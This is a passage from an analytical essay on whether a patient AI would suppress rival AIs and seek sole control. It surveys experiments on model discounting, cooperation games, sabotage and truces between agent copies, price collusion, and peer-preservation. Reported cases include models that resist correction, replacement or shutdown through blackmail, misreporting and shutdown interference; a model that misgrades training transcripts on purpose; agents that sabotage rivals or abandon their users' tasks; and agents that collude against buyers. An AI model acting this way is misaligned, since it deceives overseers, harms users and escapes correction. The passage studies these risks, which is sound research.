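None of these states was nearly as patient as an agent that cares equally about every year of the next billion. Presidents and generals worry about elections, careers and the people who would die in a war, so American restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence that a patient maximizer would show restraint. Israel's raids are also weak evidence that it would attack its rivals, because Israeli leaders feared their country might not survive the next few years and didn't need to care about the distant future to act.

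The history of states is more informative about obstacles that an attacker would face whatever its goals. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States had overwhelming air power, but some Iraqi nuclear facilities escaped attack because it didn't know they existed or where they were. An AI would also have to find its rivals before it could stop them. It might be much better at searching than a state, but a rival AI might also be much harder to find than a nuclear facility.

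Nine other countries built nuclear weapons after the United States, and none of them first suffered an attack on its nuclear facilities, so we cannot tell from these cases whether a more ruthless leader could have kept its monopoly. Iran is a better test, because its enemies were willing to attack and controlled the skies, but the strikes of 2025 did not settle whether suppression works. Much of the attackers' difficulty came from the number of sites and how deeply Iran had buried some of them, and an undivided, perfectly patient attacker would have faced the same problem.

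## How present AI systems treat the future and their rivals

States are not very patient or united, but a single AI system might be both. Researchers have tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, for several traits that the argument assumes. Recent models seem more patient than people by some measures, and they may sabotage or protect another AI, depending on the situation.

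### Sooner or later

The usual test of patience offers a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a 27-question version of this test. Its scoring assumes a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward t days away has a weight of

1/(1 + kt)

A higher k means less patience. People had a k of about 0.013, and the models' k was three to eight times lower. A reward a year away was therefore worth about 17% of its face value to people and 39% to 63% to the models.

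That is patient by human standards, but its implications for the far future depend on the shape of the curve. Suppose an AI gives next year's value a weight of 63% and faces the 1% yearly hazard from the earlier model. If every further year reduced the weight by the same proportion, the AI would need about a 98% chance of success to attempt sole control. If the weights instead followed the hyperbolic curve for a billion years, an 18% chance would be enough, because that curve falls much more slowly over long periods.

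In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a hyperbolic curve or a constant discount rate better describes how models value future money. They offered models $1,000 now or a sum between $500 and $30,000 after one to 60 months. The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while the constant rate fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic curve also fitted larger models better than smaller ones. But the main analysis left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues still consider the shape of the discount curve an open question. Delays of up to five years also reveal little about how a model would weigh a delay of a million years.

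A hyperbolic discounter also changes its mind as rewards get closer. If k were 1 per year, it would prefer $150 in 11 years to $100 in 10, but after 10 years it would take the $100. An AI like this might plan to deal with every rival before expanding, then start expanding before it had dealt with them all.

Some models can't reliably apply any time preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. When the choice came with a deadline one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen model chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. The best models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Smaller Claude models did too, but they used a crude rule that failed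 at longer horizons.

A model's patience is also easy to change. Rios-Sialer and colleagues adjusted the small Qwen model's internal activity and more than tripled the odds that it would favour a long-term answer over a short-term one. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that two reasoning models chose later rewards when prompted to think about the future.

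*LLM economicus?* (2024), an older study, found the opposite. Every model it tested discounted the future more steeply than people did, over delays of one month to 50 years. The results may differ because later tests used newer models or different questions. Models don't get to spend the money in any of these tests, so their answers may show only what they have learned about how people choose.

### When another round is likely

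In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who care enough about later rounds can sustain cooperation. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether language models respond to this incentive.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared games against one fixed opponent with games in which the opponent kept changing. People cooperated more with a fixed opponent, whom they would meet again, but five open models, taken together, cooperated slightly less with a fixed opponent. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the players had a discount factor of 0.99 and could see between zero and 80 past rounds. They cooperated less when they could see more past rounds, even though the future mattered just as much.

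*CoopEval* (2026) found that changing the chance of another round had little effect on how well repetition sustained cooperation. But *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested models in a game where players decide whether to give up something of their own to help others, and found that most cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.99, especially those designed for reasoning.

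Models from different companies may also behave differently. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic played against standard strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move. They told each model the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after each round. The payoffs were Salib and Goldstein's divided by 1,000, so the threat of retaliation can sustain peace when δ is at least 1/2.

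| Chance the match ends after each round | Discount factor (δ) | How often Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | How often GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini cooperated when the future mattered and almost never when it didn't, as the theory recommends. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to. Successful players multiplied from one phase to the next. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini grew from two of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini disappeared by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, and both models were small and are now old.

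The wording of the game can also affect whether models cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), telling models that the other player was similar to them could lead them to cooperate, but they cooperated less when the prompt emphasized differences. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check for such effects before drawing conclusions. Its test uses the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma throughout and varies the model's persona, the description of the game and the format of the past moves.

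Binding agreements appear to help models cooperate. *CoopEval* let models propose contracts, or mediators to play on their behalf, and vote on the proposals. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every participant's approval 70% to 90% of the time. One good proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate, especially if it was a contract. This fits the case for settling with rivals, although the experimenters guaranteed enforcement, which real rivals would have to arrange themselves.

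These games barely test the argument for suppressing rivals, because a player who is betrayed can retaliate in the next round. A better test would have models choose, as McBride and Skaperdas's human subjects did, between a costly peace and a fight that permanently removes the loser.

### Sabotage and truces

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an experiment that comes closer to rival suppression. Three copies of the same model each had to convert a piece of software into a different programming language. They worked on the same machine, so at most one could succeed, and none knew about the others at first.

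Copies of every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The copies began to sabotage each other and protect their own work, and some locked their competitors out. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement, but 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some of these truces came only after one copy had won by force and then given up its advantage.

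In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies agreed to hold a contest to see which language performed best. The losers then abandoned the tasks their users had given them. In one run, the copy assigned to the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, so a peaceful settlement could still involve some manipulation.

The sabotage shows that a model can attack its competitors without being told to. The copies didn't need to care about the distant future to do this, since each had a task to finish within hours and the others were undoing its work. The truces don't show that Mythos 5 would share power if the stakes were higher, because copies of one model may find it unusually easy to understand each other, and these copies could ask a human to settle the dispute.

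Competing agents sometimes cooperate at other people's expense. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still colluded by matching each other's public prices when Anthropic removed all direct communication.

### Protecting other AIs

Some models try to keep other AIs running. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper by researchers in California, tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with another AI and gave it a task that could lead to the other's shutdown. Every model sometimes protected the other AI without being asked to, using methods such as misreporting results or interfering with the shutdown. Rates of this behavior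 reached 99% in some conditions. Models protected cooperative peers more, but sometimes protected uncooperative ones too.

Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford found that agents tried to prevent a partner's shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to AOinform's news report *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026). i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, documented agents giving up their own chances of completing a task to benefit their group.

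An AI that wanted to be the only decision-maker would have reason to let another AI be shut down, so the way models protected their peers in the California experiments is evidence against a general drive to suppress rivals. But those peers were not competing for control, and a model might treat a real competitor differently. AIs that protected one another could also act together against people, and perhaps form a singleton as a group.

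The cause of this behaviour is unclear. The California researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that models may be imitating human concern for others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If either explanation is right, the models might do the same for a human colleague, and the behaviour would have little to do with loyalty to AIs.

### Acting against replacement

The best-known evidence that models resist being replaced comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair. Anthropic made blackmail look like the only way to stop him.

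In one version, Anthropic told the model to promote American interests, and the replacement had the opposite goal. In another, it gave the model no particular goal, and the company's emails said the replacement would have the same priorities. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model.

| Model | Blackmail when the replacement had an opposing goal | Blackmail when the replacement had the same goal |
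|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |

A patient maximizer would resist a successor with an opposing goal but welcome a more capable one that shared its goal. GPT-4.1's results fit that pattern. Claude Opus 4's mostly don't, since it nearly always resisted both kinds of successor. Its reasons may have been different, though. Some models distrusted the claim that the successor shared their priorities, while others asserted that self-preservation mattered.

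None of the models resorted to blackmail when they faced no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals. In another scenario, the company guaranteed that it wouldn't replace the model, but its plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Every model still leaked confidential documents at least some of the time. A conflict over goals can therefore be enough on its own to cause harmful behaviour.

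Anthropic warned that it had left the models few alternatives and had put the compromising information where they would notice it. The models may have been playing the part that the story seemed to call for. When Anthropic prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that tests can understate the danger. But in Anthropic's later simulations based on cybersecurity incidents, two other models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated. A model's written account of its situation may also differ from what drives its behaviour.

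Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of completing a goal. But Dawn Song, one of the researchers behind the peer-preservation experiments, said her team's prompts contained no such emphasis.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress with newer models on the original blackmail tests, but they found other problems by searching for new scenarios. In one experiment, they asked models to grade transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade 86% of the time when the correct grade would help train future models not to refuse. The rate fell to 17% when the correct grade would help train them to refuse.

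This is closer to suppressing a future rival than blackmail is, because the model was trying to stop a successor from acquiring values it disapproved of. But it was defending a refusal to do harm, and it mostly declined to grade when allowed to. Lynch and colleagues also chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about, so the results don't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

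Avoiding replacement is also a much narrower aim than sole control, which would require acting against projects that pose no immediate threat. In 2025, Anthropic mentioned that models might act preventively against such distant threats, but its blackmail scenario tested only how models responded when they were about to be replaced.

### Are these models maximizers?

Salib and Goldstein (2025) argue in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* that present models don't resemble the agents in the classic arguments about AI risk. Those arguments often treat an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. But language models learn largely by imitating human text, so they tend to acquire human ways of reasoning and roughly human goals. Models have become much better at reasoning without showing an obvious tendency to maximize anything.

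Salib and Goldstein also give a reason this may not last. Developers now put reasoning models through a second stage of training, which rewards them for solving problems with answers that a computer can check. This stage resembles the training of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that developed strategies people found alien. As it becomes a larger part of training, models may become less human-like and their goals may drift.

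Some evidence suggests that models act more like maximizers as they get larger. Mazeika and colleagues used thousands of simple choices to estimate how much each model valued different outcomes. They then asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. A strict maximizer would always name the outcome it had ranked highest. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. Larger models were also more opposed to changes in their values, as Omohundro predicted, but less attracted to power gained by coercion.

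Training on longer tasks might strengthen the habit of removing obstacles. Anthropic notes that more capable agents can work for longer partly because they more often get past obstacles on their own, and that agents may follow an instruction literally at the expense of broader aims. In Anthropic's software experiment, the obstacles were other AIs. Yet Mythos 5 was more likely to reach a truce than the older models, so more capable agents aren't necessarily more ruthless.

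Working on a task for a long time is also different from caring about the distant future. An agent that spends a month writing software has no use for a billion years of sole control if its goal ends when the software works. Training it on year-long tasks wouldn't necessarily make it care about the distant future. It would be more likely to care if developers gave it a goal with no end date, such as maximizing a company's profits, and trained it to value later gains as highly as earlier ones.
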